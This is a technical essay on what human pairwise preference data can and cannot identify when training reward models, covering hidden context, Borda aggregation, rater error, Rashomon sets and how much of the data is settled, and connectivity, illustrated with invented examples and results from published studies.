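A reward model normally receives the prompt and the response but no information about who is judging. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context", such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that fitting Bradley–Terry scores to such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give each response any score.

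Suppose the raters fall into two groups:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A | B | C |
| 40% | B | C | A |

A wins 60% of its comparisons, since the larger group prefers it to both alternatives. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C averages 20%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. Xing's example in the previous section had a similar result because some differences were hard to notice, whereas these raters notice every difference but want different things.

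Without C in the dataset, A would come first, so the order of A and B depends on whether the dataset includes a response that nobody likes best. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group pretends to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

B might still be the better choice if the smaller group finds A intolerable and the larger group barely minds the difference, but the comparisons can't be used to tell whether that is so. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. If 80% of its users are well off and lose one point of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it raises the average value by 3.2 points. If the poorer students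 gained only 2 points, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4 points. The data are identical in both cases, because 80% of users choose the response without the grant.

They prove more generally that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the order of responses by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows the same for average reward and anonymous choices. It also finds that DPO follows Borda count, so switching to DPO does not avoid the problem. Average utility is a debatable target, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

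Developers can also create hidden context by combining judgments that raters made on different criteria. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52% of these prompts, and the one trained on harmlessness for 4%. The combined model preferred it for 25%, a compromise that neither group of raters had asked for.

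### Recovering the groups behind the data

A developer might hope to work backwards from the pooled rates to the groups. The natural model is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. With two groups, a share w of raters has scores u and the rest have scores v, so

P(i preferred to j) = w · σ(uᵢ − uⱼ) + (1 − w) · σ(vᵢ − vⱼ).

Choice rates sometimes cannot identify the two groups behind them. If the groups are equal in size and have exactly opposite scores, every rate is 50%, whatever the scores are. However, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that exact rates for all pairs of at least five items determine the two groups, apart from their order, except for a set of scores with measure zero. Four items are too few because they give only six choice rates, while a two-group mixture has seven unknowns, consisting of three score differences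 per group and the group size. Five items give ten rates for nine unknowns.

The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) says this result closes a long-standing gap and that many others remain open. The result requires exact rates. Near an exceptional case, very different groups produce almost the same rates, so separating them could take an enormous number of choices. A typical dataset has only a few labels for each pair and doesn't include the number of groups. Earlier methods usually relied on sets of comparisons known to come from the same person or group, so developers have good reason to keep anonymous rater identifiers.

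*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, makes the stronger claim that when groups have conflicting preferences, pairwise data cannot reveal both the make-up of the groups and what each group prefers, regardless of sample size. This is too strong as a general rule, given the theorem above for two Bradley–Terry groups and five or more items.

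The paper's simulations are more convincing as a warning about fitting one model to everyone. Two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes of a response, and the fitted model gave almost no weight to any of them. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the pooled preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups. If those are errors in predicted choice rates, the model was typically off by about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for a group. As the groups moved further apart, the ratio of within-group to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32. A developer looking only at the pooled error would have missed how poorly the model fit each group. The paper therefore recommends that researchers disclose which groups the data contain, how well the model predicts each one, how much the data leave unidentified, and how far the results depend on the assumed mixture.

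Some features of a population do not show up in pairwise choices at all. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) model people's utilities for a set of items as jointly normal, so that people who like one item may also tend to like another. They prove that with three or more items, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise choice rates. For example, if all items are equally popular on average, every rate is 50% whether the correlations are strong or absent.

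Choices among three items identify how people's tastes for those items are correlated. In a classic puzzle, companies 1 and 2 run red buses, a third company runs blue ones, and people split evenly between any two of the three. If their tastes for the three are unrelated, a third of passengers choose each bus when all are available. If people care about colour but hardly about the company, half choose the blue bus and a quarter choose each red one. Likewise, three-way choices among two blunt answers and a gentle one would show whether people who like one blunt answer also like the other, which pairwise choices would not. A developer would need to know this to personalise responses.

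### Ensembles that stand for different people

If the true groups are out of reach, a developer can still build a set of reward models that reproduces how people split. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of its models that prefer a response matches the share of raters who do. Its calibration error is

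average of (share of models preferring y to y′ − share of raters preferring y to y′)²,

taken over prompts and pairs of responses. They prove that an error of ε needs a number of models proportional to at most 1/ε, however many raters there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard in the worst case, so in practice they train the models one at a time and fit each new one to the error that the previous ones left.

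In tests on four datasets, ensembles of two to four models often had a clearly lower error than any single model could achieve. That comparison slightly favors the ensemble, because the single model is only allowed to rank one response above the other. On a pair that raters split 70 to 30, such a model has an error of at least 0.09. A single Bradley–Terry model could predict 70% and have no error on that pair, but it could not give one policy the majority's preferences and another the minority's.

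A calibrated ensemble need not match the real groups of raters, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose raters split evenly on all three pairs of options A, B and C. One calibrated ensemble has a model that ranks the options A, B, C and another that ranks them C, B, A. A second ensemble uses the orders B, A, C and C, A, B. Both reproduce every pairwise rate, but no model in the first ensemble ranks B first, and no model in the second ranks A first. If a developer uses the ensemble to offer people a choice of policies, the policies offered will depend partly on the fitting method.

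The members of such a calibrated ensemble disagree because people do, whereas the reward models in a Rashomon set, which fit the data almost equally well, disagree where data are lacking. If raters split 60 to 40, the ensemble should split the same way, however much data it has. Its individual members may fit the pooled choices badly enough to fall outside the Rashomon set.

Disagreement among people and disagreement among well-fitting models can each occur without the other. If raters split 51 to 49 on a pair, then with enough data every well-fitting model gives the first response a lead of 0.04 points, so the models agree almost exactly even though people are almost evenly divided. On a pair unlike anything in the dataset, the models may disagree even though everyone would give the same answer.

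Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same distinction for their own method, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. They say that the spread represents hidden context, not a shortage of data, and would remain however much data they had. In one version of the method, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. So the spread did reflect the conflict between the two sets of instructions. A developer who mistook it for a shortage of data would buy more labels of the same kind without reducing the spread.

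### Choices that depend on what raters expect

Preference data may mislead even if everyone in a population wants the same thing, because a developer has to assume something about how people choose based on what they want. The previous section's analysis of trajectories assumed that raters add up the rewards they see. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model and argue that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. They compare two clips of a fast car. In one, the car heads straight for a wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape.

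Say that a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 1. The first clip has a return of 0 and the second a return of −1, so partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues propose regret as an alternative. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the best total reward still achievable from a given state. The first car starts out safe and ends up facing a certain crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second could do no better than the scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Under the regret model, raters tend to choose the clip with the lower regret, which here is the second.

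Knox and colleagues collected people's choices in a simulated grid world and found that regret predicted those choices better than partial return. Reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to policies that served people's stated goals better. They prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret identifies a reward function with the right optimal policies. Choices based on partial return may not, for instance when raters make no errors or see only single steps.

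The models make the same prediction when raters compare two complete answers to the same prompt, because both answers start in the same state and nothing follows either one. The difference between the models matters when raters judge unfinished work, such as the first turns of a conversation or part of an AI agent's attempt at a task. Scoring unfinished work by partial return could reward a promising start as if it were a finished result.

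The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes that raters know the best continuation. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, next to the treasure, so they prefer a clip of it moving left. A learning system that knows the real map, and assumes the rater does too, concludes that something on the left must be valuable, because it attributes the rater's choice to a goal instead of a false belief.

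"Choice Between Partial Trajectories" suggests scoring a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the clip's rewards plus the rater's own estimate of the rewards that will follow. That estimate may be wrong. The paper proves that if these scores describe the rater's choices between clips, then the rewards alone, without the estimate, describe what the rater wants in the long run. The proof assumes that a reward function can express the rater's long-run preferences and that the rater judges every clip by imagining the same kind of continuation.

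Comparing two routes to the same place shows most clearly why this works. Whatever the rater believes about the future, V(end) is the same for both routes, so it cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. The method is hard to use with language models because, if the state is all the text so far, two different responses to a prompt never end in the same state, and V does not cancel. Separating goals from beliefs would then take unusual comparisons or further assumptions about V. The method also covers only beliefs about what happens next. If a rater believes a false statement in a finished answer, V can't account for the mistake because there is no later step.

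### When every rater makes the same mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalize this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). For any reward function, some planner would produce the same behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

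Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help here, because some absurd explanations are very simple:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way automatically.
- The person wants exactly what they do at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do, and always fails.

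Each of these explanations adds almost nothing to a bare description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of human values and biases is long. Even the realistic account can be changed, by reversing both the values and the planner, into another of about the same length that fits the same behaviour. The argument depends on what counts as simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a programming language in which the true explanation is the shortest, though they consider such a language unreasonable. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about people's values or mistakes, which observation cannot supply.

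Milder versions of the reversed explanations arise in ordinary data. Suppose raters regularly choose confident answers over hesitant ones. They may enjoy confidence, or they may want accuracy and take confidence as a sign of it. A policy that serves a taste for confidence will sound certain about everything, while one that serves a desire for accuracy should express doubt.

Suppose a plain, correct answer has a true value of 2 and a polished, wrong one has a value of 0, but polish adds 3 points to every rater's impression. The raters then behave as if the wrong answer led by one point, and choose it 73% of the time. Unlimited Bradley–Terry data would identify that one-point lead exactly. Every reward model that fits the data well would rank the wrong answer first, so an ensemble drawn from the Rashomon set would agree on the ranking and give no sign of the error.

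Repeating the question would not expose the error either, because all the raters share it and it therefore adds nothing to τ. If polish impressed only half the raters, τ would be about 0.37, which would at least give a developer a reason to look into the pair.

One reply is that modest assumptions about human error may be enough to make progress. A response's utility on a given occasion can differ from its average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if these differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under a mild further condition the fitted scores rank responses by their average utility. Random slips of attention may well satisfy these assumptions, and the result doesn't require people to follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

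The Pell Grant example breaks the assumption because information about the grant is worth far more to some students than to others, while most responses are less divisive. The polished answer is a harder test because it can satisfy the assumption. If each rater's impression equals the true value plus 3 points for polish plus a random error, the random errors can be independent and identically distributed. The theorem then guarantees that the scores recover the average impression. This removes the random errors but keeps the 3 points, because every rater adds them.

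To remove that error, a developer needs an assumption about which judgements deserve more trust. Armstrong and Mindermann are somewhat hopeful because people regularly call one another irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that they share some standards. One such standard is that a judgement counts for more after the rater has checked the facts. If 73% of raters first choose a polished but wrong answer, and 88% choose the correct one after checking, the lead changes from one point for the wrong answer to two points for the right one. The developer could then estimate the effect of polish at 3 points and correct for it in other comparisons.

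The result of that calculation depends heavily on the standard. Few people would object to it for a question of fact, but for a joke or a love poem, the first reaction may be the better guide. A rater who changes their mind after an hour of analysis may only have talked themselves out of enjoying the piece. The two sets of choices would look the same whether the analysis corrected a mistake or spoiled the enjoyment. Checking also misses some mistakes, for example when the raters all consult the same wrong source.

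## Which judgements a finite dataset settles

A developer who takes raters' choices at face value still has only a limited number of them for fitting a reward model. If the reward model is linear, a short formula can be used to identify which pairs those choices settle and which they leave open.

Consider an invented dataset. Each response has two features, accuracy (1 if accurate, 0 if not) and length (1 if long, 0 if short), and its score is w₁ · accuracy + w₂ · length. Raters compare 100 pairs. In every pair, one answer is accurate and long and the other is inaccurate and short, and raters choose the accurate one 73 times. The best-fitting score gap is log(73/27), or about 1. Since that gap equals w₁ + w₂, any two weights that add up to 1 fit almost perfectly:

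| Weights (accuracy, length) | Lead of long accurate over short inaccurate | Lead of short accurate over long inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 3 |

One of these models rewards accuracy, one rewards length, and one rewards accuracy and penalises length. On the pair in the last column, they predict that raters will choose the accurate answer 73%, 27% and 95% of the time.

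### How far good fits can differ

For any pair, let d be the first response's features minus the second's. The recorded pairs have d = (1, 1), and short accurate against long inaccurate has d = (1, −1). The score gap is w · d. If ŵ is the best-fitting set of weights, the loss near it is approximately

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ),

so the Rashomon set with tolerance ε is approximately the ellipsoid

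(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ 2ε.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from ŵ. For the log-loss it is

H = (1/n) Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where the sum runs over the n recorded comparisons and p is the fitted model's predicted chance for each. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time, so close contests restrict the weights more than predictable ones.

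Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, work out the lowest score that any model in such an ellipsoid can give. They want to tell people who have been refused a loan what to change so that every near-optimal model would approve them. The same calculation works for a pair of responses if d takes the place of the applicant's features. Setting v = H^(1/2)(w − ŵ) turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius √(2ε), and the score gap becomes ŵ · d + v · H^(−1/2)d. This is largest when v points in the same direction as H^(−1/2)d and smallest when it points the opposite way, so the gap ranges over

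ŵ · d ± √(2ε · dᵀH⁻¹d).

The pair is settled if this range excludes zero. Decision analysts make a similar distinction. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls one option "necessarily" preferred to another if it is at least as good under every value function compatible with a person's stated preferences, and "possibly" preferred if it is at least as good under at least one such function.

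In the invented dataset, all four entries of H are 0.197, and the quantity that defines the ellipsoid becomes

0.197 × (change in w₁ + change in w₂)².

Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the fit to the data, so the ellipsoid is infinitely long in that direction. The gap between a short accurate response and a long inaccurate one can therefore take any value, even if raters compare another million pairs of the original kind. The same happens in any linear model when d has a component in a direction not covered by the recorded comparisons.

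H then has no inverse. Turbal and colleagues use a standard remedy, adding a small number λ to each diagonal entry. This makes the range finite, but its width depends on λ. Suppose the model has weights (0.5, 0.5), the tolerance is 0.01, and two answers are equally long but only one is accurate. With λ = 0.001, the accurate answer's lead ranges from −2.67 to 3.67. With λ = 0.1, it ranges from 0.15 to 0.85, so the pair looks settled even though no rater judged accuracy separately from length. A long answer gets the same apparent lead over a short one of equal accuracy. Turbal and colleagues use both values of λ in their experiments, so a researcher could realistically mistake the effect of λ for evidence about preferences.

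*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that the ellipsoid is exact for some models, such as ridge regression (squared error with a penalty on large weights). For the log-loss, the Rashomon set is convex but has no closed formula, according to *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019). *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) starts from the Hessian's ellipsoid and searches for the largest one that fits inside the true set. An ellipsoid inside the set can miss a model that reverses a pair, so it may label a disputed pair settled, but it never labels a settled pair disputed.

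For a single pair, convexity also allows an exact test. We refit the model with the score gap forced to zero and measure how much the loss rises. If it rises by more than ε, the pair is settled. This works because, in a convex set, the gap takes every value between its lowest and highest, so two models can rank the pair in opposite orders only if a third model in the set gives a tie.

### Adding a few contrasts

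Suppose that raters also compare ten pairs of the missing kind, a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one, and choose the accurate answer seven times. The best-fitting weights are about (0.92, 0.07), which give the accurate answer a lead of log(7/3), or 0.85. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives a range of −0.18 to 1.87, so the pair is still disputed. The exact test gives the same result, because scoring the two answers equally raises the average loss by about 0.0075, which is less than ε.

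With 20 contrasts, of which the accurate answer wins 14, the range narrows to between 0.09 and 1.60. A tie now raises the loss by about 0.0137, and the pair is settled. The ellipsoid understates this increase by about 8% in both cases, which would matter only for a pair very close to the boundary.

The first ten contrasts are also enough to settle the comparison between an accurate and an inaccurate answer of equal length, with the accurate one ahead by 0.38 to 1.46 points. Raters never compared such a pair, but its gap is the average of the gaps for the two kinds of pair they did compare, because (1, 0) is the average of (1, 1) and (1, −1). When two answers are equally accurate, the longer one's lead ranges from −0.46 to 0.61, so that pair remains disputed. A dataset can therefore settle pairs unlike any that raters saw, provided that the recorded differences combine to form the new one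 and the features add up as the model assumes.

### How large the tolerance should be

The conclusion about the 20 contrasts depends heavily on the choice of 0.01. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about 12% of the time, so many statisticians would hesitate to call the question settled.

They would usually ask whether a tie is compatible with the data. Under standard large-sample theory, the 95% confidence interval for one score gap includes zero if a tie raises the summed log-loss by no more than 1.92. This is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Dividing by the number of comparisons gives a tolerance of about 1.92/n:

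| Contrasts added | Won by the accurate answer | Average cost of a tie | Verdict at ε = 0.01 | 1.92/n | Verdict at 1.92/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.0075 | disputed | 0.0175 | disputed |
| 20 | 14 | 0.0137 | settled | 0.0160 | disputed |
| 30 | 21 | 0.0190 | settled | 0.0148 | settled |

Under a fixed tolerance on the average loss, adding irrelevant comparisons can reopen a settled judgement. Suppose that, after the 20 contrasts, the developer collects another 100 ordinary comparisons with the same 73% result. These give no information about how raters trade accuracy against length, but they make the contrasts a smaller share of the data. The average extra loss from a tie falls from 0.0137 to 0.0075, so the pair becomes disputed again at ε = 0.01. The summed extra loss stays at 1.65, so the judgement under the likelihood threshold does not change.

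The opposite problem appears in a large dataset. With 10,000 ordinary comparisons and 1,000 contrasts, 700 of them won by the accurate answer, there is hardly any doubt that raters prefer the accurate answer. Yet scoring the two answers equally raises the average loss by only 0.0075, so the pair is still disputed at ε = 0.01. This result is useful if the developer would accept any model within 0.01 of the best, because the pipeline could then return one that ranks the pair wrongly. The likelihood threshold is therefore better for deciding whether the data settle a judgement, and a fixed tolerance is better for deciding whether an acceptable model might get it wrong.

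Researchers have proposed other ways to choose ε. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) sets ε to the smallest difference in error rates at which two models' confidence intervals no longer overlap. This threshold depends on the sample size and, as the paper acknowledges, can miss small but real differences. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) recommends splitting the training data, fitting models on one part, and using the other to find the ε at which their average accuracy peaks. In its example the peak was at 0.016, and the paper recommends a slightly larger value to be safe.

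Turbal and colleagues suggest starting with an ε that allows a 10% increase in loss. The best loss in the invented dataset is about 0.59, so this rule gives a tolerance of about 0.06. The pair would stay disputed until raters had judged about 280 contrasts at the same 70% rate. That seems far too cautious as a test of what the data show, though it may be reasonable for a bank that expects to replace its model often.

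A model can fit the sample well without fitting the wider population well. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) proves that a set estimated from a sample, with a somewhat wider tolerance, contains the population's Rashomon set with probability approaching 1 as the sample grows. A pair settled throughout this wider set is then very probably settled in the population's set too. For a different class of statistical models, *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) constructs an inner set that contains only true members of the Rashomon set and an outer set that contains all of them. Both properties hold together at a stated confidence level for every ε at once, so an analyst could try several tolerances without weakening the guarantee.

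The figure of 1.92 assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the choices are independent. Independence is doubtful if a few raters supplied most of the choices. The figure also applies only to one pair chosen in advance. A guarantee for every possible pair requires a summed tolerance of 3.00 in a model with two weights, and about 2,120 in a model with 4,096. With 10,000 comparisons, the larger tolerance averages 0.21 per comparison, which is very large, and the large-sample theory is unreliable with so many weights anyway. It therefore seems more useful to report how much the fit worsens when each important pair is forced to tie than to label every pair settled or disputed at a single ε.

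### Coverage of the pairs that matter

Checking pairs one at a time does not show whether a dataset suits a whole task. Pukdee and colleagues propose a summary measure called connectivity. Write Δf for the score gap that model f gives to a pair. The version they use for real datasets is

λ_conn = minimum over models f and g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²],

where the averages run over the training pairs and the test pairs. The measure looks for the two models that differ most on the test pairs for a given amount of difference on the training pairs. If two models can agree on all the training pairs but not on the test pairs, connectivity is zero.

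For a linear model, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the feature differences in the training and test sets. Suppose half the test pairs in the invented example are contrasts. The original 100 comparisons have a connectivity of zero. Adding ten contrasts makes 9% of the training pairs contrasts, against 50% of the test pairs, so connectivity rises to 0.09/0.5, or about 0.18. With 20 contrasts, it is about 0.33. The calculation does not use the labels, so a developer can check coverage before paying anyone to compare the responses.

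Connectivity enters a lower bound on accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs that the fitted model ranks in the same order as the true scores r*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ max over k > 0 of [ P(|Δr*| ≥ k) − D · C / (k² · λ_conn) ].

Here C reflects the flexibility of the model class, the number of comparisons and the choice of δ, and D is a constant. The bound works because an error in the estimated gap can reverse a pair only if it is larger than the true gap. If 90% of test pairs have true gaps of at least one point, and the average squared error in the gaps is 0.2, then at most 20% of pairs can have errors of one point or more, so the model must rank at least 70% of the pairs correctly. More data reduce C, but low connectivity can cancel much of the benefit.

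The theorem assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the true scores belong to the model class. It does not give a value for D, so a developer cannot use it to calculate a guaranteed accuracy. In practice, it shows what to look for in a dataset, namely large true gaps and good coverage.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic preferences by changing how the rejected responses were chosen. Connectivity fell by a factor of more than 100 when almost all of them were very bad, and also when almost all were nearly as good as the best. Accuracy was poor in both cases, although high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes that if every rejected response from a language model is obviously bad, a reward model may learn to favour the right format or a refusal but learn little about subtle truthfulness. Zhao adds that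 if the two responses are too similar, the labels become noisy and expensive.

### A test on four preference datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also measured connectivity on real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs by fitting a linear head to features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model whose own weights they left unchanged. They tested all four reward models on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instruction-following. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the correct answers.

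| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many safety comparisons, had larger margins than SHP but lower connectivity, and the models trained on them were less accurate. UltraFeedback also had a larger margin and lower connectivity than SHP, but the model trained on it was the most accurate. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that both quantities matter and that connectivity helps explain differences that margins alone do not.

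This only weakly supports using connectivity as a diagnostic. With four datasets and two explanatory quantities, many explanations would fit. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly higher accuracy. The margins also come from the fitted models, whereas the theorem concerns the true margins. Accuracy was measured as agreement with Skywork's model, which may make mistakes.

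The most puzzling figure is UltraFeedback's own connectivity, which is about 0.0009 but would be 1 if the training and test pairs came from identical distributions. The new labels cannot explain this, because connectivity does not depend on which response wins. The smallest eigenvalue depends on the one direction, among thousands, in which the training pairs vary least compared with the test pairs, so chance differences between the two samples, or details of the estimation, could greatly affect it. A developer would do better to use the measure to compare datasets than to aim for a particular value, and should also check which direction produces the result.

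### Features that occur together

The invented raters always saw accuracy and length together, and real datasets contain weaker versions of the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat it as a causal question about what raters would choose if someone changed one property of a response and left the rest alone. They list assumptions under which one can answer it from recorded choices. A few features must capture everything about the text that affects raters, and no hidden factor may influence both which texts a rater sees and what the rater chooses. Every combination of the features must also have some chance of appearing, a condition they call latent positivity.

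The original 100 comparisons violate latent positivity because no answer is both short and accurate. If such answers are possible but rare, unlimited data would still separate the effects of length and accuracy, though a finite dataset may contain too few of these answers to do so. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of complete and concise answers, which are uncommon because completeness usually takes more words.

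To measure the damage, they built training sets from UltraFeedback with different correlations between truthfulness and instruction-following. They labelled the pairs using a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then tested the fitted models on new sets of pairs, some with the same correlation as the training data and others with a negative one.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy at a negative correlation |
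|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, ordinary held-out accuracy fell by less than two points, while accuracy on pairs where the features tended to conflict fell by almost seven. A developer who looked only at ordinary held-out accuracy would see only the smaller loss. The gap between the two accuracies was already 4.8 points when the training features were uncorrelated, so some of it has another cause, but it roughly doubled as the correlation rose. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the problem is not confined to extreme cases.

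Differences between prompt writers can cause a similar problem. Medical experts may ask more technical questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A model trained on their choices could wrongly predict that everyone prefers jargon when the topic is medicine. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both the texts raters see and the choices they make.

HH-RLHF has this structure, because its helpfulness raters mostly saw requests for assistance and its harmlessness raters saw prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added synthetic labels to vary how often the rater's objective matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, reward models that received the objective as an input were less than 55% accurate on mismatched examples, barely better than guessing. This was true of all three model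 designs they tried, including one trained to remove information about the objective from its internal features. Accuracy improved once the training data contained some mismatched examples, and the more elaborate designs then helped considerably. A better design can therefore make more use of a few informative comparisons, but it still needs them in the training data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers vary one feature at a time. In the invented example, researchers could shorten an accurate answer and ask raters to compare it with a long inaccurate one. The raters would still decide which response is better, unlike in the edited pairs that Pukdee and colleagues warn about.

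Researchers can intervene only on features they have thought of. Suppose that the accurate answer in all 120 invented comparisons was also the more polite one. Under the two-feature model, the pair of a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one is settled at ε = 0.01. If politeness becomes a third feature, the data cannot separate it from accuracy, so the pair of a short, accurate, rude answer and a long, inaccurate, polite one is disputed, with an unlimited range. The original result holds only if politeness makes no difference or continues to accompany accuracy. Whether a pair is settled therefore depends on the class of models considered, and leaving a feature out of that class can make the data look more decisive than they are.

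### What changes in a deep network

The calculation applies directly to a linear head on fixed features. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store and invert. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) applies a similar method to the last layer of an image classifier. It calculates how far the weights can move in a chosen direction before the loss reaches its limit, without storing H.

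The formula can fail even for a linear head if the head has as many features as there are comparisons. The head can then usually rank every recorded pair correctly, and scaling up all its weights keeps reducing the loss. No set of weights minimizes the loss, so the ellipsoid has no center, and the weights that training returns depend on a penalty or on when the developer stops training.

Training the rest of the network as well changes the features, so the difference d between two responses is no longer fixed. Two networks can then disagree about a pair because they represent it differently. The full Hessian of a model with eight billion parameters would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Approximations exist, but they describe only the neighbourhood of one solution. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so other good solutions may lie far away, and a path between two of them may pass through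 bad models. Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only local variety in neural networks.

Their experiments suggest that the local picture can still be useful for small networks. In the results they highlight for three tabular datasets, at least 98% of their recommendations still worked on the alternative networks they tried, some retrained from scratch and others made by perturbing the original weights. But they had tuned ε on validation data to achieve this robustness, and the datasets had fewer than 10,000 rows, so the results are weak evidence about a reward model with billions of weights.

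The linear calculation is more reliable when it finds a dispute than when it finds agreement. If the reference loss stays the same, allowing the whole network to change can only add models to the Rashomon set, so every pair disputed among linear heads remains disputed. Pukdee and colleagues make the same point about connectivity, which can only stay the same or fall as the model class grows. But if training the whole network achieves a much lower loss, and the developer measures ε from that new minimum, the linear heads may no longer count as good fits, and some of their disputes may disappear. A pair that every good linear head ranks the same way may still become disputed when the whole network can change, because a network with different features may fit the data just as well and reverse the ranking.

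## How disagreement among near-equal models is measured

To measure how much near-equal reward models disagree, a developer has to collect some of them and count how often they conflict. The count depends on how the developer found the models, which responses the models score, and which models the developer was willing to consider. A better way of counting can't remove that last dependence.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

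Marx and colleagues use two measures. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the Rashomon set departs from the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model does so. For m pairs of responses, let c(r, i) be 1 if model r ranks pair i in the opposite order to the reference model, and 0 otherwise. Then

ambiguity = (1/m) Σ (max over r of c(r, i))

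discrepancy = max over r of ((1/m) Σ c(r, i)),

where both sums run over the m pairs.

Suppose the set contains a reference model and two rivals, and a developer tests them on ten pairs. One rival reverses the reference model's ranking of pair 1, and the other reverses its rankings of pairs 2 and 3. Together they reverse three of the ten rankings, so ambiguity is 30%. The most that either rival reverses is two, so discrepancy is 20%.

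Ambiguity, the share of disputed pairs, measures how many rankings depend on the choice of model. A developer considering replacing the reference model needs the discrepancy, which depends on which model is the reference. The two rivals disagree with each other on all three disputed pairs, so starting from either one would have given a discrepancy of 30%.

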